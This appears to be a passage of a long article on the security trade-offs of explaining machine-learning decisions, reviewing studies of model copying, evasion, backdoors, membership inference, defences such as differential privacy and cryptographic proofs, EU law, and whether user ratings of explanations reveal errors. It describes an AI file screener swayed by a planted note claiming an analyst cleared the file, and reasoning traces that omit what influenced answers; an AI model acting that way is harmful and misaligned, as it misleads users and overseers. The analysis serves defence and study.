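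The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter responses only for suspected distillers. Most customers would see the normal output, but a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse responses without knowing it. Developers would also have to make the changes hard to detect, since the agencies say that the Chinese companies already test for such countermeasures.

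### A good lesson can be a poor guide to the model

A synthetic trace doesn't have to resemble the real one to be good training material. In some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, synthetic traces worked better than real ones. When the helper had learned from R1's own traces, Qwen scored 74.1% on a set of competition maths problems after training on synthetic traces made without summaries, compared with 72.2% after training on the real traces. The researchers think the real traces were less effective because they contain dead ends, while the synthetic ones lead straight to the answer. An outsider usually can't check whether a synthetic trace resembles a commercial model's hidden one, but someone copying the model only needs the traces to improve the student.

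The traces that DeepSeek allegedly requested from Claude may also have little to do with how Claude found its answers, because a model that explains an answer after giving it may just produce a tidy justification. The traces could still be useful for training another model.

An attacker who wants to fool the model has a stronger reason to care whether the trace is faithful. Lu and colleagues review evidence that language models' explanations for biased or wrong answers can omit what influenced those answers. In one 2025 study they cite, reasoning models' explanations often omitted hints that had affected their answers.

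Suppose a language model screens suspicious files and is easily swayed by a note claiming that another analyst has already cleared the file. If its reasoning traces discuss only the technical evidence, an attacker who relies on them will try to disguise that evidence and overlook the note. If a trace mentions the note, it reveals the weakness immediately. An attacker could also discover the weakness without any trace, by adding such a note to a file the model had flagged and seeing whether the verdict changed.

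## Would withholding explanations make a system safer?

Withholding explanations blocks some attacks and slows others, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can query the model freely. It also makes the model's mistakes harder for honest users to spot and challenge. Several proposals therefore keep explanations but limit what they reveal or who can read them, though these limits usually make the explanations less useful to readers.

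### The case for secrecy

Some attacks need information that only the operator can supply. An outsider can't compute the exact gradient of a hidden network, and if the operator doesn't produce SHAP reports, nobody can use them to reconstruct a customer's income. Explanations also let attackers replace thousands of queries with a few ordinary-looking requests.

A published explanation is also hard to withdraw. Operators sometimes release a simple model as an overall explanation of a complex one. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Naretto and colleagues in which such a simplified model could reveal more about who was in the training data than the original did. Query limits don't help after the release, because the attacker has a copy of the simplified model.

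Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of a different secret, namely whether an operator has defended its image classifier against altered images. Their attacker can't test images on the target beforehand, so the attacker alters an image until it fools a practice model, then sends it to the target once. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better on average when the practice model matched the target, with both defended or both undefended.

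The table shows the share of images that the target misclassified under one attack, VNI-FGSM. The images come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With no attack, undefended models misclassified 24.2% and defended ones 28.3%.

| Attacker practises on | Target is undefended | Target is defended |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended model | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| A defended model | 34.8% | 36.4% |

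If the operator announces whether it is defending the model, the attacker picks the matching practice model. The operator then does best by defending, and the error rate is 36.4%. If the operator keeps its choice secret, it can lower the error rate slightly, to 36.1%, by choosing at random and leaving the model undefended about 22% of the time, because the attacker can no longer be sure of picking the matching practice model.

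So secrecy leaves the operator about 0.3 percentage points better off in this case. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on two image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Openness left the operator between 0.02 and 1.04 points worse off in 11 of the 18 cases and no worse off in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, openness left the operator 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10.

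They conclude that transparency can conflict with security. That seems right, but the effect is tiny, probably because attackers can guess that a sensible operator will usually defend its model. On CIFAR-10, practising on a defended model raised the damage VNI-FGSM did to defended targets from 3.4 to 17.2 percentage points. Secrecy did not reduce that damage, because the attacker would practise on a defended model anyway.

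The operator could even publish the 22% figure. At those odds both practice models work equally well, so knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker, who would need to know which model will receive the image. Fenaux and colleagues don't consider publishing the odds, because their transparent operator has to announce one fixed choice.

The study is also weak evidence about explanations, because whether a model is defended is a single yes-or-no fact, while explanations reveal something new about each decision and an attacker can collect many of them. Publishing explanations could help attackers by much more than one percentage point, as it did in some of the copying experiments, or it could not help them at all.

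### What secrecy doesn't protect

An operator that stops providing explanations still has to return decisions, and attackers can derive explanations from those. Oksuz and colleagues describe a membership inference attack by Ma and colleagues that uses only the predicted label and at most 500 queries. The attacker works out which features matter, then uses that to choose informative variations of a record. The attack is precise partly because it concentrates on records that look especially vulnerable, which means it misses many others.

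Protecting one kind of output does little to protect another. A defence called MemGuard alters a model's confidence scores to hide which records the model was trained on. Liu and colleagues tested it against their explanation-based attacks on images, which still ranked a training image above a new one about 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, if a system hides its explanations but returns exact scores, attackers can still use the scores.

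Withholding explanations also leaves the underlying weakness in place. If a malware detector relies too heavily on one feature that attackers can remove, hiding that fact may delay an attack, but only changing the detector fixes the problem. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing the weakness in the explanations and reporting it.

Withholding explanations would deprive honest readers of more than the chance to report faults. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) say people use explanations of decisions about them to check that their data are correct, appeal against faulty reasoning, consider legal action, improve their circumstances or ask for more information. A rejected loan applicant who gets no reason can do little of this.

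Keeping a model secret also makes it easier for its owner to cheat. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a bank could make decisions with one model and explain them with another, or choose LIME settings that make a discriminatory decision look innocent. The bank has a motive, because an applicant could use an honest explanation against it in court. Catching the bank would require comparing many decisions and explanations, but an individual applicant sees only their own.

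### A principle from cryptography

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. Designs tend to leak, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a design.

The principle fits machine learning models badly because they have no separate key. A model's weights are both the design and the secret, and every answer reveals a little about them. Replacing the weights means retraining the model, and the new model may have many of the same weaknesses. The attacks in Fenaux and colleagues' study work only because images that fool one model often fool others.

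Current models also fail Kerckhoffs's test. Even the defended ImageNet models misclassified 36% of images altered by an attacker who had never queried them, and an attacker with their weights could do more damage. For now, an operator that wants to stop such attacks has to keep some things secret. The principle is still useful for testing, because an operator that assumes attackers have good explanations will find weaknesses that secrecy would hide.

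### Explanations with extra conditions

Zhong and colleagues propose a method called Faithful Defense, which gives a true reason for a decision while revealing little about the rest of the model. It works on models made of rules, such as "reject if income is below 5,000". If an applicant were given that rule as the reason, an attacker could predict the decision for everyone with an income below 5,000. The method might instead give the reason that the model rejects people aged 20 or under with incomes below 5,000, which is also true but covers far fewer people.

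To build such an explanation, the method:

1. finds the rule that led to the rejection
2. lists other conditions that are true of this applicant
3. adds a few of them, chosen so that the combined description fits as few people in the training data as possible

If an earlier explanation already covers a new applicant, the method repeats it instead of revealing something new. Finding the best combination of conditions can be slow in theory, but a version that adds one condition at a time usually took less than a tenth of a second.

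Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets, with an attacker who could make 2,000 queries. On two of them, the attacker's copies of the model were usually less accurate with this method than when the system quoted the original rule or added random conditions. Sometimes the method's explanations helped the attacker hardly more than no explanation. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. Compared with LIME explanations, the method sometimes protected the model as well or better for the first 1,000 queries, then slightly worse.

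The model would reject everyone who met the conditions in their explanations. Treating LIME's explanations as rules, by contrast, would have rejected 3% to 20% of the people the model accepted. But this test checks only whether the listed conditions are enough for a rejection, not whether the model used them all. In the example, the explanation listed age even though it had nothing to do with the decision, so an applicant might wait until their next birthday to reapply, or suspect age discrimination where there was none.

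Zhong and colleagues reply that the owner could split the rule into two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then give a real rule, but the applicant would be just as misled about what to change. Faithful Defense protects the model by adding conditions that a minimal explanation would leave out, so it is faithful only in a weak sense. It also leaves the real reason in the list of conditions, and Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether the method makes evasion harder.

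### Noise with a privacy guarantee

Another approach is to add random errors to explanations. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about how much an output can reveal. It requires that, for any two possible values of the protected information,

probability of an output given one value ≤ e^ε × its probability given the other

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 1, no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one value as under the other.

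*XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) uses this guarantee to hide which features matter most to a malware detector. It swaps some of the top features with others a little further down the ranking, favouring swaps that damage the explanations least. It then adjusts the SHAP scores for each file to match the new ranking. The swaps are permanent, so an attacker can't remove them by asking for the same explanation many times and averaging the answers.

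They tested the method against a version of Severi and colleagues' backdoor attack. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the share of malware that got past a LightGBM detector fell from 77.8% to 10.2% at ε = 1. For a neural network it fell to 5.3%, but at ε = 10, a much weaker guarantee. The altered explanations were about as good as the originals at identifying features whose removal would change the detector's score. In one example, fewer than 10 of 2,351 features had noticeably different scores in the altered explanation.

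This is a good result against an attacker who relies on the operator's explanations. But Severi and colleagues' attack also worked when they chose the trigger using explanations from a substitute model, which XRand does not alter. The 10.2% figure therefore probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker.

Other methods protect the people whose records are in the data. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) defines a guarantee that covers a whole sequence of explanations, so that together they reveal little about any one record used to produce them. The operator can instead train the model with differential privacy, by limiting each record's influence and adding noise during training. Oksuz and colleagues note that explanations computed only from such a model keep its guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover a new customer whose data the explanation describes,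 and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

Private training can also ruin a model. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) trained private models on four datasets, with ε between about 0.01 and 5. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that always chooses the more common answer in the data.

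| What the model predicts | Ordinary model | Private models | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84.6% | 73.7–76.1% | 75.9% |
| Credit card default | 75.1% | 37.9–69.3% | 77.9% |
| Reoffending | 75.8% | 63.3–65.7% | 63.5% |
| Hospital readmission | 56.5% | 50.0–50.5% | 50.0% |

The private models were rarely better than the trivial model, so there was little in them to explain. Better training might have reduced the damage. Allana and colleagues also tried synthetic training data and adding noise directly to the explanations. In the best case, their defences cut the risk of an attacker inferring someone's sex, race or age by 49.47% without harming the model or its explanations.

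### Changing the output without a guarantee

Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested less demanding changes on 15 explanation methods for images. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME and SHAP, they searched for settings that leaked less about the training data. For simple gradient methods, they capped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and then added random noise.

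Leakage here is the share of training images an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other images. The headline figures are a 46.5% to 95% reduction in leakage and an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. Some individual results were better. On CIFAR-10, leakage from LIME fell from 10.26% to 0.12%, a cut of about 99%, and leakage from SHAP fell to zero. But some methods still leaked a lot afterwards. Anchors, which explains a decision with a short rule, exposed 20% of the training images on CIFAR-100, down from 43%.

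The 3.3% figure is weak evidence of whether people would find the explanations useful, because it measures stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. An explanation that was the same for every image would get a perfect score. Adding only noise to saliency maps of road signs improved the score by 88%, and the researchers think this is because the noise already accounts for the small changes used in the test. They chose stability because a measure of faithfulness gave very different values for different explanation methods.

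The attack's results may also overstate the original leakage. When the researchers trained the attack on training images and new images from the same source, it identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of training images, little better than guessing. It did much better when the new images came from a different source, so it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart.

A defence without a formal guarantee may work against one attack but not another. Oksuz and colleagues cite a model-copying attack in which small changes to the explanations altered the copy's accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points. They also warn that an attacker may be able to combine repeated noisy explanations. A defence needs testing against attackers who know about it and adapt.

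### Limiting queries and readers

Query limits make attacks that need many attempts harder. Fenaux and colleagues consider them the main protection against an attacker who can query a model but not see inside it. Limits are less effective when each answer contains a detailed explanation. Oksuz and colleagues note that copying a model with counterfactuals can take few enough queries to look like normal use, and that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. The evidence on how well limits work in practice is mostly indirect.

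Query limits can also make each explanation more valuable to an attacker. In the example of the 100-feature detector, an explanation was useless to an attacker with eight attempts but decisive for one with a single attempt. An operator that sets strict query limits but still returns full explanations loses much of the protection. Limiting explanations too would work better, for instance by explaining only decisions that a customer asks about.

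An operator can also reserve fuller explanations for vetted readers. A security company might show its own analysts complete SHAP scores, give an outside auditor controlled access, and tell a software developer only that the installer's compression caused the alert. The operator can also encrypt stored reports, delete old ones and record who opens them. Oksuz and colleagues list these measures as proposals that nobody has tested against the attacks they reviewed. The measures should help most against leaks of other people's reports, but they can't stop a trusted reader from sharing an explanation or an outsider from deriving one.

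### Proving that an explanation is genuine

ExpProof deals with the risk that an owner who keeps a model secret will falsify its explanations. The owner first publishes a commitment, a string of data that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each explanation, the owner sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that shows the owner ran LIME correctly on the committed model and reveals nothing else. The owner and customer both contribute to the random numbers LIME uses, so the owner can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient explanation.

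Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three sets of income and credit data. Making a proof took up to 1.5 minutes, while checking one took at most 0.12 seconds. A more elaborate version of LIME, which starts from a nearby point with the opposite decision, took almost five minutes. The neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, so proofs for large models could take far longer.

The proof shows only that the owner followed the procedure. The explanation can still be unfaithful, because LIME can be wrong and an owner could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. An attacker learns as much from a proven explanation as from an unproven one. The system mainly lets an owner keep the model secret while still proving to customers that the explanations were produced by following the procedure.

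### What EU law requires

Some operators can't legally withhold explanations. If a company makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which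 decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR therefore doesn't require companies to publish gradients or a full list of weights, which are especially useful for copying a model. But an account of how different data would have changed the result is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can reveal where the decision boundary lies. The risk is smaller than in the copying experiments because the right covers only a person's own data, so a lender doesn't have to explain its decisions on thousands of made-up applications.

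Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have serious effects and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and lending. People can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI system played, which again reveals far less than the model's weights would. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and regulate these high-risk systems until as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal didn't delay Article 86 itself, but the article would have little practical effect until the rules defining high-risk systems applied.

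These duties mostly don't apply to the systems that face the most determined attackers. A malware detector's classification of a file is not usually a decision about a person, and the AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

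## Do people rate explanations lower when the model is wrong?

People tend to rate explanations slightly lower when the model is wrong, but the difference is often too small to rule out chance. Ratings seem to follow errors most closely when readers can already see that the answer is wrong. Ratings could help most in exposing a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason, but they are less reliable in that case.

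### Rating the answer and rating the reason

If a model relies on something irrelevant, a faithful explanation will show it. A reader who knows the subject should then find the explanation odd and rate it low, so the operator can learn of a problem without knowing the right answer.

A reader who gives an explanation a low rating may think the answer is wrong, or may accept the answer but dislike the explanation. Complaints about answers are useful, but people can make them without an explanation. For example, a developer whose harmless installer keeps getting flagged can report the mistake without knowing what caused it.

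Complaints about a model's reasons can reveal problems that are otherwise hard to see. Suppose a malware detector flags a malicious file only because its author used a particular compression tool. The verdict is right, so the detector's accuracy looks fine and no customer complains. But the detector would miss the same malware if its author switched tools, and would flag harmless programs compressed with the original tool. An analyst who read the explanation could notice the weakness before either error happened.

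Low ratings of explanations can reveal a model's weaknesses only if the explanation is faithful, the reader recognises a bad reason, and the rating reflects the reason rather than the reader's opinion of the answer. Experiments suggest that all three conditions often fail.

### An experiment in which ratings followed errors

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a study in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023). The study used active learning, in which a model selects the cases where its predictions are least certain and a person labels them. The model used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve online participants saw each prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. For each of 40 cases, they said whether the prediction was right and then rated the explanation.

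On average, the 12 participants rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of incorrect ones, F(1,11) = 14.38, p < 0.01. If there were no real difference, a gap this large relative to how much it varied from person to person would occur less than 1% of the time. This held both for a model that had barely started learning and for one that had learned from about 200 answers.

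Twelve people is a small sample, and the conditions were favourable. The model was simple enough for the bar chart to show exactly how it weighed each feature. Participants also had 20 practice cases with answers and a guide to how often people with each characteristic had high incomes. The result is about average ratings, so it doesn't show how often a single low rating would indicate an error.

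Participants also rated each explanation just after judging the prediction, so they may have rated some explanations lower because they had already rejected the predictions. Ghai checked whether the ratings gave any information beyond those judgements. Participants rated the explanations of rejected predictions somewhat higher when the prediction was right, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.10), and there was no such difference for predictions they had accepted. The ratings therefore gave no clear sign of the errors that participants had missed, which are the ones an operator most needs help finding.

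### Experiments that found little difference

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics to rate five kinds of explanation, including LIME. The explanations were for models that predicted whether film reviews were positive and whether people had high incomes. The students rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal told them to ignore whether the prediction was correct.

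| Model | Average rating when right | Average rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.44 | 4.12 |
| Income | 5.09 | 4.64 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but both were in the predicted direction. The study had only 39 test sessions, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

*HIVE* (2021), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested image explanations on a much larger group of nearly 1,000 people. Participants looked at a bird photograph with an explanation of a model's prediction and decided whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanation. With GradCAM, which highlights the regions that most influenced a prediction, participants believed 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of incorrect ones. The gap was widest for ProtoPNet, a model that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its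 training images, with participants believing 73.2% of its correct predictions and 53.6% of its incorrect ones.

Kim and colleagues also showed people explanations for four possible answers side by side and asked them to pick the right answer. With GradCAM explanations, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

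Explanations from language models produce a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates answers to JEEBench problems, which were mostly too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong. Each of four groups saw a different kind of explanation: DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer written afterwards by another model, or arguments on both sides. Participants judged whether each answer was right and whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached the answer.

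The table shows the share of answers that were actually wrong, worked out from the published results.

| Explanation | Wrong answers among those rated helpful | Wrong answers among those rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 45% | 56% |
| Summary of the trace | 48% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 49% | 53% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 57% |

In all four groups, answers were wrong more often when people rated the explanation "unhelpful", but the difference was never more than 11 percentage points. With about 200 responses per group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

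When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they thought the answer was right 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they didn't. The answers were actually right 55% and 44% of the time, respectively. So these ratings were a poor guide to whether the model was right, although they were a good guide to whether participants believed it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, came closest to testing the most valuable case. They trained image classifiers to rely on spurious cues, features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. One of their medical classifiers learned to associate a hospital's tag on an X-ray with the patient's age group. It can be accurate as long as the tag keeps appearing on patients in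 that age group.

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. Participants saw either no explanations or one of three kinds: SmoothGrad saliency maps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept someone has chosen, such as stripes.

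| Explanation | No warning: ordinary model | No warning: model using a cue | Warning: ordinary model | Warning: model using a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The numbers are median ratings. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants clearly rejected the flawed models only when they had received a warning and were using TCAV.

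That is a fair test of whether a person would stop a bad model from going into use. An operator watching for a change in ratings could use a smaller effect, and the one-point drop with SmoothGrad and TCAV might be enough. But participants rated whole models, not individual explanations, and the ratings were noisy. Among participants who received the warning but no explanations, the flawed model even got a higher median rating than the ordinary one.

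A saliency map can highlight a hospital tag only on images that contain the tag, so a user who never sees such an image has nothing to object to. A backdoor trigger is hard to spot for the same reason. A careful user might also give a sound model a low rating because its explanation is unfaithful. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps often highlighted a cue that the model didn't rely on.

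People can object to a reason when they can see it and have an opinion about it. One of Ghai's participants complained of "too much weight put into being married", and another questioned why being female should count against someone. They could do this partly because everyone has some idea of what affects income, but few customers of a security company know which imported functions should make a file suspicious.

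### What else affects ratings

An explanation can make a mistake look more reasonable. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), people rated how correct a model's readings of handwritten digits were, from 1 to 5. As an explanation, some participants also saw the three most similar images from the training data. If the model had misread a 6 as a 0, for example, these might be zeros that looked like sixes.

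People gave wrong readings an average rating of 1.62 without explanations and 1.82 with them. A second experiment found a similar increase, from 1.24 to 1.40. The researchers think the examples showed people that the model was behaving consistently, given what it had learned. The effect was small compared with the difference between right and wrong readings, since right ones scored about 4.7 with or without explanations. However, people were rating the answers, and nearly anyone can tell digits such as 6 and 0 apart.

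People also became more lenient as they saw more mistakes. In the first experiment, they gave wrong readings an average rating of 1.23 when 3% of the readings were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were. Their trust in the whole system fell, but an operator who looked only at the ratings of wrong readings would have thought the model was improving.

Users may also prefer explanations that are longer or more persuasive. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.458 between an explanation's length and people's ratings of it. In the JEEBench study, participants found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, even though it came from a model that hadn't produced the answer. They found the real reasoning trace helpful only 56.5% of the time. They also accepted 58% of the wrong answers that came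 with the one-sided argument, more than with any other explanation.

People can also feel that they understand a model without being much better at predicting what it will do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people who rated an explanation more highly were better at predicting the model's behaviour. They estimated that a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points.

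In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested explanations of systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it achieves. They trained versions of a system to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as quickly as possible. Then 100 people tried to work out each version's goal from explanations of its moves. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

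| Explanation | Correct goal identified | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next move almost as well as the video, but with the description they did little better than guessing. They rated the forecast lowest, even though it was the second most useful. An operator who used ratings to choose between the description and the forecast would pick the less useful one.

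People do sometimes rate the most useful explanation highest. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several kinds of help on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants rated explanations from a language model highest for clarity, understanding and trust. They also overcame 47.5% of the model's errors with these explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its predictions. This is probably because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, whereas checking a saliency map of a bird requires knowing what distinguishes the species.

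### Why the results differ

The studies probably disagree partly because they asked people different questions. Ratings differed greatly between right and wrong answers when Ford and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct. They differed much less when Hase and Bansal asked people to judge only the reason. Ghai's participants rated the reason just after judging the answer. The studies also used different models, explanations and participants. None of them tested the same explanations with different instructions, so they can't show how much the wording matters.

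Whether people know the right answer probably matters too. People could see that a digit was wrong, but most participants in the bird and JEEBench studies couldn't check the answer. In the JEEBench study, participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time without any explanation, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve it. But knowing the answer isn't enough to make people rate the explanation lower, since Hase and Bansal showed participants the correct answers and still found no significant difference in ratings.

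Readers need some expertise to judge an explanation, because they need some idea of what a good reason would look like. In Ghai's study, explanations seemed to help participants who did well on the practice cases and mislead those who did badly. The weaker participants were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw an explanation than when they saw only the prediction. So the users who most need to be warned about a wrong answer may be the least able to flag it with a low rating.

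The faithfulness of the explanation also limits what a rating can reveal. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line charts on which shading marked the part that supposedly determined an AI's decision. They had simulated the decisions, so they knew which part mattered and could misplace a set amount of the shading. People who saw perfectly placed shading predicted the decisions 69% of the time. When 55% of the shading was in the right place, accuracy was 52.5%, little better than guessing. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the decisions only when the shading was perfect. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that even a small loss of faithfulness might make ratings much less informative.

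Finally, many explanations may be too hard for their readers to judge. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students, many with industry experience, to explain a tool that screens for diabetic eye disease, with some explanations for patients and others for nurses or volunteers. The researchers judged, without testing the explanations on patients or nurses, that 88% of the students' solutions would be inscrutable to people without machine learning expertise. Professional designers would probably do better. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. A patient who gave that list a low rating would do so whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

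### How many low ratings would mark an error?

Even if ratings followed errors fairly well, most low ratings would still be for correct answers, because a working system gives far more of those. Suppose a system gets 5% of its answers wrong. Users give low ratings to the explanations of 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. These figures are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous to the hypothesis. Out of 10,000 rated explanations:

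- 500 are for wrong answers, and 200 of these get low ratings
- 9,500 are for right answers, and 950 of these get low ratings

So only 200 of the 1,150 low ratings, or about 17%, mark an error. In general, the share is

e × w ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

where e is the system's error rate, and w and r are the shares of wrong and right answers that get low ratings.

In this example, a case with a low rating is about three and a half times as likely to be an error as a case picked at random, so low ratings would help an analyst decide what to check first. But the analyst would have to check almost six low ratings to find each error, and would miss the 300 errors that got no low rating. Low ratings are also more reliable when the system is wrong more often. About 4% of them would mark an error if the system were wrong 1% of the time, and half would if it were wrong 20% of the time.

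The published experiments suggest that the assumed figures are optimistic. The table applies the same formula to the results from the bird and JEEBench studies, still assuming a 5% error rate. In the bird study, a low rating means the participant didn't believe the prediction, and in the JEEBench study it means the participant didn't find the explanation helpful.

| Explanation | Low ratings for wrong answers | Low ratings for right answers | Share of low ratings that would mark an error |
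|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| Birds: ProtoPNet | 46% | 27% | 8% |
| Birds: GradCAM | 33% | 28% | 6% |
| JEEBench: reasoning trace | 49% | 38% | 6% |
| JEEBench: argument for the answer | 18% | 16% | 6% |

Picking answers at random would find errors 5% of the time, so a single low rating in these studies would be very weak evidence of an error. Most participants couldn't check the answers, so experts might do much better. Pooling ratings from many users would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't help if they all found the same wrong answer convincing.

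Confusing explanations would make low ratings an even less reliable sign of error. If 30% of the explanations in the assumed example were so confusing that everyone rated them low, the share of low ratings that marked an error would fall from 17% to about 8%.

The calculation can understate how useful ratings are, because it counts every low rating of a right answer as a false alarm. Some of those 950 ratings might come from analysts who noticed that the detector was relying on a compression tool. The operator couldn't tell these from complaints about jargon using the scores alone. Asking separately about the answer and the reason, as Ghai did, would at least identify cases where someone accepted the answer but objected to the reason.

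## Can low ratings reveal an attack?

Low ratings can reveal an attack only if an honest person sees the resulting explanation and notices something wrong with it. Attackers who copy a model or probe it for private data request the explanations themselves, so nobody else has a reason to rate them low. Evasion and backdoor attacks can show bad explanations to honest users, and participants in one laboratory study rated such explanations very low. But attackers can falsify explanations or make a wrong answer sound convincing.

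### Who sees the explanation?

Low ratings can warn of an attack only if someone other than the attacker sees the explanation. A malware author whose file gets past a detector won't complain about the explanation, and neither will a fraudster whose loan application succeeds.

| Attack | Does an honest person see the explanation? | Would it look wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with the attacker's own file or application | Rarely | Possibly |
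| Evasion with something sent to other people, such as spam | Only if the system explains what it lets through | Possibly |
| Poisoning that makes the model worse for everyone | Yes | Often |
| Backdoor | Only if the trigger is in something an honest person submits or reviews | Often, unless the attacker fakes it |
| Model extraction | No | No |
| Membership inference | No | No |

Ratings of explanations are poorly suited to detecting evasion attacks because explanations usually accompany alerts, and a successful evasion attack produces no alert. Analysts who investigate only flagged files won't see an explanation for a malicious file that the detector let through, unless the operator also asks them to review a sample of unflagged files. Spam that gets past a filter is easier to catch because recipients can see the mistake, but they can report it without an explanation.

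Low ratings are probably most likely to reveal an attack when the attack is poisoning. In the 2008 attack on a spam filter, the filter started blocking legitimate mail. If it had explained this by listing ordinary words such as "meeting" and "invoice", users could have objected to the reason as well as the decision. The words would also have helped the operator work out which training emails to check.

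The model works normally during model extraction and membership inference. The attacker gets correct answers with ordinary explanations, and other customers notice no change. The person whose record the attacker is checking probably doesn't know about the query. Ratings might fall if the operator responded by making its explanations vaguer, but that would be a reaction to the defence. An attacker who sends thousands of queries without rating any explanations would also lower the share that get rated, but many honest users never rate anything either.

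Even an honest reader needs enough time and knowledge to notice a problem. Vadillo and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has to act before anyone can check its reasons. They expect almost any attack to work on users with no expertise, for example in malware classification. An expert will usually recognise a wrong answer, so the attacker needs an ambiguous input. For example, the input could be a photograph of two objects, with an explanation that highlights the less important one.

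An attacker could also exploit an expert's mistakes. Suppose a doctor misreads a scan that the model would have read correctly. An attacker could alter the scan slightly to make the model agree with the doctor, who would then have no reason to give the explanation a low rating.

### Explanations from backdoored language models

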